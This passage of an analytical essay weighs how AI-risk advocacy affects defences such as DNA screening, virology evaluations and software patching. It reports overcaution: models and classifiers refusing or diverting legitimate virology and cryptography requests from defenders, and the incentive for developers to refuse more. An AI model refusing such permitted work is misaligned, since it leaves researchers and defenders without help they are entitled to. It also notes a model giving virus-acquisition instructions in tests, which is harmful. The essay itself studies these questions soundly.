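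Some groups do no direct defensive work. PauseAI and ControlAI campaign, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mainly studies and promotes a halt to superintelligence. Their donors could have funded defences such as respirators instead. It is less clear that their staff would otherwise have strengthened defences, since a good campaigner may not be good at repairing software or developing vaccines. When Anthropic delayed training, by contrast, it moved technical staff into security and safeguards.

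The shortage of funding for defence has much larger causes than safety advocacy. The money at stake in these campaigns is small compared with the sums involved in unrelated government decisions. In 2022, before the main campaigns to restrict AI, President Biden asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, and Congress did not provide it. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, after the health secretary questioned the technology's safety and effectiveness. The federal cybersecurity agency CISA lost about a third of its staff that year.

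Political attention is harder to measure. A legislator who spends a month on a superintelligence ban has less time for hospital security, and Saxe's complaint that too few network defenders take part in AI policy suggests this trade-off may matter. But concern about AI can also draw politicians' attention to defences they would otherwise neglect, as the defensive half of the June 2026 executive order suggests.

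### Warnings, tests and demand for defences

DNA screening is probably the best example of a defensive policy that resulted from a warning. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate committee that AI might soon help many more people to carry out biological attacks. That October, an executive order on AI told officials to write rules for screening synthetic DNA. Under the resulting framework, researchers with federal funding would have to buy from suppliers that check their orders and customers. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen.

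Many people besides Amodei gave such warnings, and biosecurity experts had wanted compulsory screening for years. Concern about AI seems to have helped them get a policy they already supported. But after the government changed, a new executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace the framework before it had achieved much.

Defenders can also learn from testing what to expect. In 2025 SecureBio, CAIS and others published a test of 322 difficult questions about practical virology. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities, and OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the test. Such a result gives a health department reason to prepare earlier, but it also gives AI developers reason to block virology questions, which may hinder other defenders.

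Zelikow and colleagues explain most fully how such evaluations could support defence. Governments would first find out what the worst people and hostile states could do with the most advanced models, then use this knowledge to develop countermeasures and decide which preparations to fund. For example, if a government found that AI makes moderately skilled hackers much more productive, it might pay to secure small hospitals that only highly skilled attackers could previously have broken into.

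Ordinary safety tests would not be enough, because company evaluators test what a customer could do with a particular product, whereas an enemy could train its own model on military or criminal data. Zelikow and colleagues therefore want governments to work, under strict security, with models "specifically designed, trained, and tested for their capacity to do terrible harm". They compare this to vaccine research, in which scientists have to handle dangerous pathogens and sometimes create them.

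Their plan supports the objection's first premise, since they expect countermeasures to need advanced AI as well. They also argue that governments will depend on strong private companies at the frontier, so keeping those companies innovative is part of defence. A long halt to frontier development would fit badly with this, and so would the Ban Act's rule on precursor traits unless it exempted government research.

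But Zelikow and colleagues accept limits. They want independent evaluation of product risks and think elected governments, not evaluators, should weigh those risks against the benefits. They would also keep the organisation that assesses threats separate from regulators, partly to protect companies' secrets. This separation could encourage companies to be frank about their models' abilities, but it might also leave regulators less informed when they decide whether a model is safe to release.

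congress.wiki describes a Senate bill that would put some of this into law. A federal programme would test advanced AI systems and use the results to develop recommendations for containment, contingency planning and reducing the risks. This is a better model for defenders than a test that merely decides whether a company may release its product, because even a failed test would produce something they could use.

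Newman's article for CAIS proposes delaying the release of better tools for finding flaws until defenders have used them privately on widely used software, fixed what they found and distributed the patches. Project Glasswing follows roughly the first part of this plan. The plan is sensible, but if Anthropic had to wait until every flaw was fixed, the backlog in open-source software could keep its models private for many years, during which other developers would release similar ones. A fixed deadline, with money for repairs, would be more realistic.

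### Blame and stigma

Advocacy could also harm defence by making developers afraid of blame. Companies already have more reason to avoid helping a criminal than to avoid refusing a defender. More public concern about misuse gives them still more reason to avoid helping criminals, so a cautious company will tend to refuse more requests, including some from defenders.

Even people who want more defensive AI can add to this pressure. Nouri criticises Anthropic because, in tests, its Opus 4 model gave detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses. He doesn't say how often the model refused vaccine researchers. The criticism is fair, but the easiest way for a developer to avoid it next time would be to make its model refuse more questions about viruses.

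The incentive is real, but it is much harder to show how many refusals result from it. In the clearest case, Anthropic's wider cyber classifier of late June, the pressure came from a government order, not a campaign. The August update to Fable 5's biology classifier is some evidence against a lasting effect, because Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it diverted while public worry about AI was still high. Researchers' complaints may have contributed to that cut.

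The evidence that advocacy puts people off dual-use research is only anecdotal. The refusals Grubbs describes in cryptography came from models, not from disapproving funders or universities. The closest historical comparison is research on dangerous pathogens after 2001. Researchers did not leave that field en masse, as critics had feared, but its funding was rising quickly. A young researcher deciding whether to study AI-assisted hacking today has no such guarantee of funding and might be easier to discourage.
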